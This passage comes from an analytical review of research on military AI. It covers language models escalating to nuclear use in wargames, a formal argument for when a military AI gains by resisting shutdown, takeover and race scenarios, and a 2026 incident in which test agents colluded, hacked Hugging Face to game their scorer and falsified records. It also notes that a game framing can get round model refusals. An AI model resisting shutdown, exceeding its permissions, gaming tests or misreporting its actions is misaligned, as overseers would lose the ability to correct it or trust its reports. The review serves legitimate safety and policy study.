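In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that the models' behavior comes from their training data. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and there is much less writing on how to end a nuclear war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express their doubts in closed meetings that are not part of any model's training data.

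Both explanations could be right. An order to win might lead a model to draw on coercive material in its training data that it would otherwise not use. League and Dawson propose an inexpensive test of a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying only who sets the goals and whether there is a menu. This would show how much of the escalation comes from the game, though it would not settle the role of the training data.

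### The same model in different tests

Two studies from August 2026 tested newer models than Payne did and found very different rates of nuclear use. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 short scenarios and asked eight models for advice, five times per prompt, which produced about 380,000 answers. In half of the scenarios, which concern a crisis or a war, the model can recommend no escalation, a conventional threat or attack, or a nuclear threat or attack. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22% depending on the model.

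The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, since real nuclear doctrines also differ. Differences between runs of the same prompt are harder to defend. All five runs gave the same advice on only 43% of the crisis prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

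Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made a nuclear launch much more tempting. Two countries compete for a fictional resource, and the model advises the only one with nuclear weapons on the last move. Its leaders expect it to win. A nuclear launch guarantees victory, and the enemy cannot retaliate. In one version, the model's side is so far ahead that it will win without launching. GPT-5.2 and three other models each launched in all 30 English-language runs of that version.

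Touchent presented the task as a board game because several models refuse to answer when asked directly whether to launch, and the prompt never mentioned that anyone lived in the other country. Destroying a country only to remove a little uncertainty looks like terrible judgement, but the game framing makes the result a poor guide to what a model would advise in a crisis it took to be real. It also suggests that an official could get around a refusal by describing a real crisis as a game.

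GPT-5.2 took part in both of these tests and in Payne's, which makes it possible to compare them:

| Test | GPT-5.2's nuclear use |
|---|---|
| Single questions about a crisis, with no order to win | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne's tournament without a deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne's tournament with a deadline | 100% of games |
| Last move against a defenceless enemy, with an order to win | 93–100% of answers |

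Each game contains many choices, so Payne's percentages would be higher than a rate per answer in any case, but this cannot account for the whole range. GPT-5.2 has no single level of aggression that a test could measure. An army that had tested it only in Payne's open-ended games would have thought it too timid.

The language a model works in can also affect how often it launches a strike. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 40% of Touchent's runs in English and in none in Japanese. When the sides were evenly matched, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. When it was winning and the prompt was in English, it launched 93% of the time if told to think in English and 37% if told to think in Japanese. In Japanese, it often brought up the moral consequences of the strike, which the prompt had not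 mentioned. Most models showed no such effect, because they launched nearly every time in any language.

### Whether better models escalate less

No study isolates the effect of a model's ability on how readily it escalates. That would require running successive versions of a model through the same game with the same instructions. Models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but the games changed too, so the 95% in Payne's tournament doesn't show that escalation has increased since Rivera and colleagues' study. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

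The evidence on whether more capable models escalate less is partial and mixed. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than those Rivera and colleagues used. Stronger reasoning did not reduce catastrophic choices, and in some simulations models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Touchent's results include three sizes of Claude, though not all of the same version. When their side was losing, Haiku, the smallest, launched in 10% of English runs, Sonnet, the middle size, in 97%, and Opus, the largest, in 90%. When the sides were evenly matched, the rates were 33%, 93% and 0%.

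One reason not to expect a steady trend is that a better player should escalate more in a game that rewards escalation. Claude won more of Payne's games than either rival and reached nuclear use in more of them. A more informative game would sometimes reward restraint, so that a model had to work out when to use force. It would also need human players, to show whether models make that judgment any worse than people do.

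### Advice, commanders and weapons

In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne says, "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos." He adds that models already advise human strategists and will do so more as they improve. These experiments mostly test this advisory role. The models read a description of a crisis and choose a course of action in words, as a decision-support system might.

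None of the experiments required a model to recognise a target, interpret a radar signal or react within a second, so they provide almost no evidence about today's autonomous weapons. A drone that dives at fuel canisters does not run on a language model and was not trained on texts about nuclear strategy. The experiments would be more relevant to an AI commander built on a language model, if a state ever gave one authority to fire.

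Inconsistency would be more dangerous in an AI commander than in an AI adviser. Suppose that a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five. An officer who asks it once has a 20% chance of getting that advice, with no sign that other runs would give different advice. An officer who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it at least once, and any differences between the answers are a reason to think again. A commander that acts on its first answer gives no such warning. Over 20 similar decisions, it would have a 99% chance of making the threat at least once.

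When an AI model only advises, its mistakes affect a decision only if a person accepts them, and none of these experiments measured how often people would. Jensen and colleagues want researchers to test next whether a model's tendencies change the decisions people make with its help.

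## Military systems that pursue aims of their own

Two drone swarms that start a flash war are following their programmers' instructions, and so is a language model that launches a nuclear strike to win a game. In the most frightening version of the argument, people understand what is happening and order the system to stop while there is still time, but it carries on because stopping would keep it from achieving its aims.

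### Why a machine might refuse to stop

A military AI could pursue aims of its own without hatred or consciousness. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would tend to share some subgoals, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Writers on AI safety call these instrumental goals, because they are means to almost any end. An AI that defends a capital against bombers cannot do its job if it is switched off, and it can do it better with more radars and interceptors.

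Suppose a military AI's only goal is to protect the capital. It estimates a 90% chance that the capital survives if it stays in charge and a 60% chance if officers switch it off and take over. It can try to make a shutdown impossible, but if the attempt fails, the officers will notice and switch it off. Let s be the chance that the attempt works, and q the chance that the officers would switch off a well-behaved system anyway. The capital's chance of survival is 90 − 30q percent if the system behaves well and 60 + 30s percent if it resists. Resisting is therefore better whenever s is greater than 1 − q.

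If the AI expects a 5% chance of a shutdown, resistance is worthwhile only if it is more than 95% likely to work. But once the order to shut down has come, shutdown is certain unless the AI resists, so any chance of success is enough because a failed attempt leaves it no worse off. Such a system could follow orders for years and then resist when its owners most needed it to obey. A weak system would behave well simply because its resistance would fail, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

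Designers can change this by making obedience a goal too. In this example, an AI that values obeying a shutdown order as much as 30 percentage points of protection never gains by resisting. But it is hard to tell whether training has produced such a goal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that training rewards an AI for what it does, while many different goals could lead to the same behaviour. Leading models can also often detect tests, and sometimes behave differently when they do.

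Developers would train an AI commander in simulated wars, rewarding it for deceiving the enemy, surviving attacks on its computers and fighting on after losing contact with headquarters. Human soldiers learn the same skills and rarely mutiny, so the training need not make an AI disloyal. But if it became disloyal for some other reason, it would already be good at hiding it. Military secrecy would also keep most outside experts from examining the AI.

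A military off switch would be less dependable than a civilian one. An enemy could win a battle by faking an order to stand down, so engineers would have to make the AI reject any order it could not verify. If an attack had killed the officers who held the codes, a genuine order might look just like a fake.

### From obedience to conquest

Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, add military power to the list of instrumental goals. They argue that an AI whose goals cover the whole planet, or have no end date, will have rivals and will need a way to defeat them. The rivals could include the people who built it, governments, teams working on other AIs, and those AIs themselves. Even an AI built to do good would need this ability, because it would have to protect people from its rivals. They count hacking and other bloodless methods as military means,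 so an AI could militarise in their sense without conventional weapons.

How violent the struggle becomes depends partly on how far apart in time the competing AIs appear. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within a year, the second AI would appear about eight hours after the first. They concede that most AI teams are not trying to build general intelligence, and with five serious competitors the average gap would be about two months. A longer gap helps the first AI only if it improves fast enough to use the time. If progress is slow, they expect several AIs of similar strength, which would invest more in destructive weapons because none could win by subtler means.

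Their most interesting argument is about which AI would get that far. An AI that rebels early has to escape from its owners while improving itself, and these tasks conflict because escape is easier for a small program and self-improvement is easier for a large one. An AI whose owners help it avoids this conflict. The owners most eager to help an AI gain power over the outside world are likely to be armed forces, or people who think like them. The first AI to dominate might therefore be an obedient military system for most of its existence, like the one Gubrud feared in 1997, and turn on its owners only after winning. The calculation about the capital supports this, because early resistance makes little sense if it is likely to fail.

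Long preparation for war might also change the AI's aims. Turchin and Denkenberger expect a military AI to prefer violence to negotiation because it is better at violence, and they think it might always find another possible enemy to arm against. They compare it to the Soviet Union, which promised to improve workers' lives but spent a vast share of its resources on weapons. They also translate a passage from Stanisław Lem's 1959 novel *The Investigation*, in which each superpower builds a strategic computer. Each computer first demands to be made bigger, and parliaments lose the right to refuse because a debate would let the other side get ahead.

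The argument is weaker for limited goals. A system ordered to keep one strait open until the end of June has a reason to avoid being shut down in May, but little reason to conquer anything. Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that only an AI that seeks global dominance will obtain it. That may be true, but it does not show that any AI will seek dominance.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) questions another assumption, that a capable AI would naturally try to improve itself. Turchin and Denkenberger themselves point out that an AI would have to control any stronger successor it built, the same problem people had with the first AI. They expect the AI to look for a solution, but a cautious AI might not build the successor. Its owners could still upgrade it, and in an arms race they probably would.

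### A race to superintelligence

Rendall and colleagues describe three risks in a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. A country might fall behind, or the race might start a war, and both of these risks are familiar from earlier arms races. The third risk is that people lose control of the AI, whichever country builds it.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument against Americans who want their country to race to build superintelligence. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent. Katzke and Futerman accept this for the sake of argument, but argue that an AI able to defeat every other army could presumably defeat its owner's too. Losing control of it would therefore threaten the state that built it as much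 as a rival's victory would.

If AI could give one state a decisive advantage, humans would also be more likely to lose control of it. Such an advantage probably requires extremely rapid improvement, perhaps because AI takes over AI research, since other states could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Safety methods that worked on one generation might then fail on the next, with almost no time to invent new ones. Meanwhile, the race would give each state a reason to move researchers from safety to capabilities. A superintelligence built for war would also have to pursue goals autonomously, and a system that does so might resist being shut down.

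A rational government might build a superintelligence even if it could lose control of it. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. So the United States builds one. If it were sure that China would hold back too, it would face a 10% risk from building and none from holding back. Katzke and Futerman conclude that each side would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, much as in the delegation game when accidents do serious harm.

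Rendall and colleagues add that the least careful developer could decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. They also see a problem of crisis stability between people and machines. If people suspect that an AI will soon be too strong to stop, they have a reason to shut it down now. An AI that expects this has a reason to act first, even if both sides would have preferred to cooperate.

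Some people see misalignment as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could use part of it to work on safety. But the lead may be too short for that. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in 13 months. This is a problem both for Aschenbrenner's plan and for the assumption that the leader would gain a decisive advantage. A rival that close behind would have powerful AI of its own, unless progress suddenly became so fast that a lead of a few weeks was enough.

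None of this shows that loss of control is probable, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar's review from the same year. She found it hard to be extremely confident either that such AI is a large threat to humanity's survival or that it is no threat.

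### How war could weaken supervision

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) examines civil wars, proxy wars and other conflicts short of a direct clash between great powers. It suggests that these wars, too, make people more likely to deploy a misaligned AI system and give it dangerous powers, and less likely to notice or stop it when it misbehaves.

A government that is losing a war has little time for safety testing, especially if safety measures make a system slower or less capable. If years of fighting have worn down its administration, AI may take over the work of missing officials, with access to secret data and permission to act without approval. A misaligned system would then have more power to pursue a hidden aim, and fewer people would be left to notice what it was doing. Outsiders might not see a failure inside a war zone or be able to tell whether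 AI had caused it. Even if they could, they might have no safe way to reach the machines. Different armies' systems could also interact in ways that no one could predict from each system alone.

Kempkey and colleagues raise doubts about every step. Leaders at war may avoid unpredictable systems because a failure could be disastrous, and senior American officers' caution is consistent with this. Making systems safer may barely reduce their performance. AI could improve record-keeping in a weak state, and satellite pictures make war zones easier to watch. Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition over AI creates, and the whole argument depends on the warring sides obtaining highly capable AI.

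They call this the most speculative of their hypotheses. They judged how likely AI was to increase the risk of terrorism, but found so little direct evidence about loss of control that even rough estimates would have been falsely precise. The strike on Minab fits part of the pattern, since investigators reportedly blamed staff cuts and overreliance on AI, among other causes. But nothing suggests that Maven had an aim of its own, and people can lose control just by depending on AI.

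### What AI agents did in 2026

Better evidence on whether AI systems overstep their limits comes from outside war. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The attack at first seemed to be the work of one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

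The much larger number comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to pass anyway. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked.

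This looks a lot like pursuing instrumental goals. Nobody had told the agents to organise or to enter another company's computers, but both seemed useful for passing the test. The agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, yet over 90% of those in contact at the time quickly joined in. At least a fifth showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

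Self-preservation fits less well, because a number of agents risked failing their own tasks, and some ended their own runs, to get information for the group. As an instrumental goal, survival is only a means, so an agent can give it up when others will carry on with the same aim. This could make a war worse, because threatening individual machines would do little to deter such a group.

One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a post for the blog Planned Obsolescence. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) says that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Still, these agents were pursuing a test score, which OpenAI had given them a reason to do, and were not seeking power for its own sake. The attack faded partly because many of their runs ended.

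Disobedience can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments in which a total of 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with a faulty test. They could pass the test only by breaking a rule in their instructions. In the main experiments, which used one of OpenAI's models, 7% of agents broke the rule when working alone, but 94% broke it after seeing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated.

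Vaid also found limits to the spread. In networks of 256 agents, 12% were cheating after three rounds when honest agents sent warnings, compared with 30% when they didn't. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and tested only programming, so the results don't show whether the pattern would hold for rules about whom to attack. But an army that tested its machines one at a time might learn little about how they would behave in large groups.

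AI companies also assess the risk from their own models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

### How much depends on superintelligence

Most autonomous weapons are too simple to pursue aims of their own. A drone that looks for fuel canisters may hit the wrong thing, but it doesn't plan ahead and has no model of who owns it. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise place autonomous weapons at the lowest level of military AI and think they may be its safest part. The higher levels consist of systems that plan strategy, control whole forces, warn of nuclear attack, design weapons or conduct cyberattacks. Each of these could fail catastrophically even without improving itself.

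Armed forces are already bringing general-purpose models into this higher-level work, as the Pentagon did when it added Claude to Maven. A disobedient system may be easiest to imagine in cyber operations. MINT's *AI in War and by the Military* describes a 2025 argument by Dubber and Lazar that the most urgent threat from military AI comes from agents that plan and carry out entire cyber operations. Such agents do not have to be superintelligent. They can copy themselves and run on many computers at once, so destroying one machine would not stop them.

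Narrow systems can also work against their owners' aims without planning to. Chin and colleagues argue that people stay in control only if the goals of a system's parts are compatible enough with each other and with the overall goal. If a government wants a ceasefire while its targeting software still ranks strikes by the number of vehicles destroyed, the software will work against the ceasefire.

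The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will rise rapidly to superintelligence. His paper "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2025), which Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest sceptical papers, argues that the idea relies on implausible assumptions about growth. Much depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Suppose an AI's first round of self-improvement adds 10% to its original ability. If each later round adds half as much as the one before, the total gain never reaches 20%, but if each adds a fifth more than the one before, the gain after 20 rounds is over 1,800%.

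Nobody knows which pattern is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues see early signs of acceleration in AI agents' current work on AI engineering. That work shows that AI helps, but it doesn't show that each round of improvement helps more than the last. If Thorstad is right, the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* is much weaker, because a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap. Turchin and Denkenberger's argument is less affected, since they expect slow progress to produce several rival military AIs. Even a system no better than a good general could do great harm by refusing an order if it already commanded an air force.

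A hostile superintelligence, on the other hand, might not need anyone to give it an army, so keeping AI out of weapons would be little protection against it. Turchin and Denkenberger think an AI able to develop sufficiently advanced technology could probably take over without killing anyone. Rendall and colleagues compare people who hope to control such an AI to small children trying to control an adult.

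Military deployment matters more for AI that is less capable than this. Turchin and Denkenberger expect an early rebellious AI to have only crude options, such as provoking a nuclear war. That would be much easier for an AI that already ran a country's missile-warning system than for one that first had to break into it. In the capital example, weapons and authority raise s, the chance that resistance works, without making the AI any smarter. An armed system could therefore become dangerous at a level of ability where people could still stop an unarmed one.

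A hostile AI could seize a state's weapons even if the state never gave a machine authority to fire. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks an AI would probably avoid building a conspicuous arsenal and might seize existing nuclear weapons. Remotely piloted drones could also be targets, because an AI that took over their radio links could replace the pilots.

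## Whether smarter machines would make crises safer

Human leaders misread each other, panic and break promises, so keeping them in charge does not guarantee restraint. AI that assessed opponents more accurately than leaders do might make crises safer.

### The best case for capable AI

In 1950 Washington discounted Chinese warnings about Korea. An AI adviser could have compared those warnings with Chinese troop movements and told the president that China probably meant them. It would not have been tired or afraid to contradict a famous general. Rendall and colleagues on balance fear an AI race, but they accept that AGI might suffer less from the emotions that distort human decisions, and that it could help monitor arms control agreements and make promises binding.

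Uncrewed weapons might also calm a crisis, because their loss kills nobody. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. After a drone killed three American soldiers in Jordan in January 2024, President Biden ordered strikes on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Two incidents under different presidents prove little, but RAND's wargame also suggested that destroying machines provokes less retaliation than killing people. However, its players attacked machines more readily. Attacks may therefore become more common even if each one provokes less, and it is unclear which effect is larger.

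Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives. Her essay "Racing Toward Clarity" appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She fears a long interim in which states cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. She writes that similar uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. AI is even harder to assess than missiles, because progress is hidden in data, code and private computing centres. She therefore thinks it would be safer to get through the interim quickly, provided governments can follow each other's progress through signs such as published test results and computing power in use.

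Kreps wants AGI to serve as "cognitive infrastructure", a forecasting tool that controls no weapons. It could estimate how much sanctions would hurt the economy of the country imposing them, or how a blockade would affect a rival's domestic politics. Governments and companies would build their own simulators but agree on common rules for testing them. Kreps considers uniform forecasts an advantage because rivals who expect the same consequences are less likely to misread each other, although critics complain that AI makes writing and art more uniform.

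Her argument depends more on openness than on speed, and she concedes that a state may end up worse off if it opens up while its rival stays secretive. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed does harm. Two years earlier, he writes, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had a few days or weeks. A faster race might shorten the interim but fill it with unreliable systems.

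It would also be hard to know whether the simulators were any good. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that nuclear theory rests on a small number of crises and limited wargames, and that AI could test its assumptions across many more scenarios. But James Fearon, a Stanford political scientist who also wrote for the 2025 volume, notes that there are no real data to check forecasts of such events against. If two governments relied on similar simulators, both might confidently make the same mistake.

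### How much to trust the machine

Even an accurate AI adviser helps only if people trust it to the right degree. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) considers AI for particular tasks, such as warning of a nuclear attack, rather than AGI. He expects people to be more enthusiastic about these systems at first than their reliability justifies. In that situation, people tend to accept a machine's judgement over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. In one experiment he cites, people with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to flag, and followed its advice even when instruments that were always right contradicted it.

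Horowitz expects that after some disappointments, people will trust AI less than it deserves. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though faster breech-loaders were already a mature technology. An army that similarly distrusted good AI might ignore a system that correctly identified an apparent missile attack as sunlight on clouds. With enough experience, people's expectations should match what the technology can do.

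Horowitz thinks the risks a state takes with AI in the meantime depend mainly on its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state sure of this ability gains little from automating its response and could lose everything through a malfunction, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in the first minutes has more reason to take the risk. He therefore expects North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, to be more tempted than the United States. Autocrats may also like machines because they distrust their own soldiers.

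Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet, and his hopeful last stage may take a long time to arrive. Rifles changed slowly enough for soldiers to learn what they could do. If an army spends three years learning an AI model's weaknesses, its suppliers may have replaced the model several times by then. Officers who watch for nuclear attacks also get no practice with real ones.

### War as a failed bargain

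Better judgement would not end war if war can be rational. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that fighting destroys lives and money. If both sides could foresee the outcome, they would do better to agree on it without fighting. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 by fighting, whether it won or not. War is then worth 0.4 to each, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4. Fearon asks what could keep rational leaders from reaching such a deal.

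One obstacle is private information. Leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than their opponents do, and they can get a better deal by exaggerating. Suppose each side has a secret weapon and believes it has a 70% chance of winning. After subtracting the costs of fighting, each expects a war to be worth 60% of what is in dispute, and no division gives both that much. They could reveal the weapons, but a weapon that relies on surprise loses its value once the enemy knows about it. Claiming to be strong does not help, because a bluffer would make the same claim.

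AI could reduce this problem by detecting hidden forces and comparing a government's words with its preparations. But AI is itself hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation unaware that its rival had already hacked its systems. Fearon is more hopeful, arguing in a 2025 essay that commanders who suspect an enemy has hacked their systems will have less confidence in any complicated attack, which could make them slightly more peaceful.

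The other obstacle is that states may see a good bargain but be unable to commit to it. No world government enforces deals, so a state that would later gain by breaking its word cannot make a believable promise. Fearon uses this problem to explain preventive war, in which a state attacks a rival before the rival grows too strong. The rising state would promise to be generous later, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it is strong. Better forecasting does not solve this and may make it worse, because the declining state can foresee the shift in power more clearly.

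Fearon also considers whether states fight over prizes they cannot divide, though he finds this explanation less convincing. Powell (2006) argues that the underlying problem in such cases is commitment. Sole control of a superintelligence might be indivisible, for example, but two states could draw lots for it and avoid a war if each trusted the other to accept losing and to treat the loser decently after winning. The blog post *Will Competition over Advanced AI Lead to War* applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and also treats the inability to commit as the greater danger.

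### When a rival is about to pull ahead

Suppose one of the two states expects its chance of winning a war to fall from 0.5 to 0.2 once its rival has superhuman military systems. Each side still loses 0.1 by fighting, and the new balance of power will last so long that only the later division of the prize matters. Attacking now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the state. If it waits, its rival will have a 0.8 chance of winning and will expect 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so the rival will concede at most 0.3. The state therefore does better by attacking, although both sides would prefer a permanent even split.

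If the state's chance of winning falls only to 0.35, the rival will later expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a war and can concede up to 0.45. This is more than the state would get by attacking now, so a rival that offers nearly 0.45 will avoid a war. In general, no later offer can match an attack now if the state's chance of winning falls by more than the two sides' combined costs, which are 0.2 here.

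The rival can also make concessions before the shift. If the years before the shift were worth a fifth of the total, the rival could give up the whole prize until then and 0.3 of it afterwards. The state would then get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, which is again more than it would get by attacking. But superintelligence might arrive too suddenly for such concessions, and a state that expects it to settle the balance of power permanently will care little about the few years before it arrives.

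In principle, AI could also make the rival's promise believable. The rival might program its forces never to demand more than half the prize and let the other state's AI inspect the code. But the rival would still own the machines and could reprogram them after the inspection.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

A figure of 0.1 is far too low for the damage each side would suffer in a war between nuclear powers. If the damage is 0.3, an attack now is worth only 0.2 to the declining state. Even if that state's chance of winning later falls to zero, its rival will still concede up to 0.3 to avoid the damage. The declining state therefore does better by waiting, however far it falls behind, as long as it can still retaliate. If superintelligence could disarm the declining state, its rival would have no retaliation to fear and so no reason to concede anything, and attacking for 0.2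 would be better than waiting.

In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that superintelligence will not end nuclear deterrence. Nuclear weapons changed international politics because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. This is why even a far stronger country cannot safely invade North Korea. To escape the threat, a state with superintelligence would need either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence.

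A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If there are 200 targets and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each, the chance of destroying them all is 13%. At 99.9% per target it is 82%, which leaves almost one chance in five that something survives to hit a city. The defender can also add decoys, move its forces at random, and keep its command computers disconnected from outside networks.

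Fearon argues that states would respond to missile defence in equally varied ways. Russia has worked on a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because of American missile defences. A desperate state could smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers do with drugs. Fearon notes that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields. He concludes that reaching AGI second is no reason for panic or for costly and dangerous policies.

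This is a strong argument about invasion, and Fearon acknowledges its limits. AGI could still help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed owner does not consider vital, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons. If AGI even slightly weakened a state's ability to retaliate, the state's efforts to restore that ability could create new dangers. Fearon also grants that a machine able to control people's minds would overturn his conclusion, and says he has no considered view on AI with aims of its own.

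Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends more on what leaders expect from AGI than on what it can actually do. A government that wrongly expects its rival to disarm it has the same reason to attack as one that expects this correctly.

### Deterring superintelligence by sabotage

If a state tries to gain dominance through superintelligence, its rivals will wreck the project, Hendrycks and colleagues expect, because they will fear both that it will succeed and that the state will lose control of the AI. If every state understands this, none will try. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

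The attackers would begin with spying and covert sabotage, for example by having an insider corrupt the training data. They could then openly attack a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant, bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it impractical to protect these projects. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and hackers and disloyal employees could still damage it. To keep sabotage from growing into war, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. AI inspectors could check a site and report only whether it complied, so its owner would not have to reveal any secrets.

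In the bargaining model, sabotage is attractive because it costs much less than war and might prevent the shift in power that makes war worthwhile. But deterrence also requires states to leave a rival alone when it holds back. The same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a superintelligence, and Brundage doubts that signs visible from outside are enough to tell which. A government that cannot tell may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

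Secrecy creates another problem. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training often goes wrong anyway, so sabotage can look like an ordinary failure. They also say that each side's readiness to attack must be common knowledge. A developer who mistakes a successful attack for a software bug learns nothing about the rival's resolve. Developers may also mistake a real bug for an attack and retaliate. Mueller, too, sees attribution as a serious difficulty for any state that hopes to deter such attacks by threatening punishment.

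Mueller also observes that when an attack takes few resources, even a tiny chance of success may make it worth trying. Sabotage could therefore become routine, and he warns that preventive attacks between the United States and China might trigger a major war. Or China might not attack at all. It could let American companies do the expensive research, steal the results and concentrate on using them better. Sabotage would destroy the work China hoped to copy, so the standoff that Hendrycks and colleagues consider the default would not exist.

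Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest nearly the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defences against an enemy's AI, without trying to win the race or slow it. This would weaken deterrence by sabotage, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, states can tolerate a rival getting ahead. But his argument does not cover a superintelligence that escapes its owner's control, so Hendrycks and colleagues still have a reason to want a project that might create one stopped.

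### Nuclear threats that a machine carries out

Horowitz's imagined blockade of Cuba relied on automatic weapons to make a threat more believable. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), released in 2025 as *Out of the Loop*, tested whether automating a nuclear threat makes it more believable and makes people more willing to back down.

In a September 2023 survey, 800 British citizens read about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, while others read that an AI system would launch automatically and that Western intelligence had confirmed it was switched on.

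Respondents who read about the automated system rated the probability of a Russian launch 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide, and the probability of an accidental launch about 13 points higher. Of those who read about the automated system, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9% of the other group. In a second survey, of about 1,060 people, Schwartz and Horowitz no longer stated that the computer would have the final say. Respondents again found automated threats more credible, but the effect on willingness to back down was not statistically significant.

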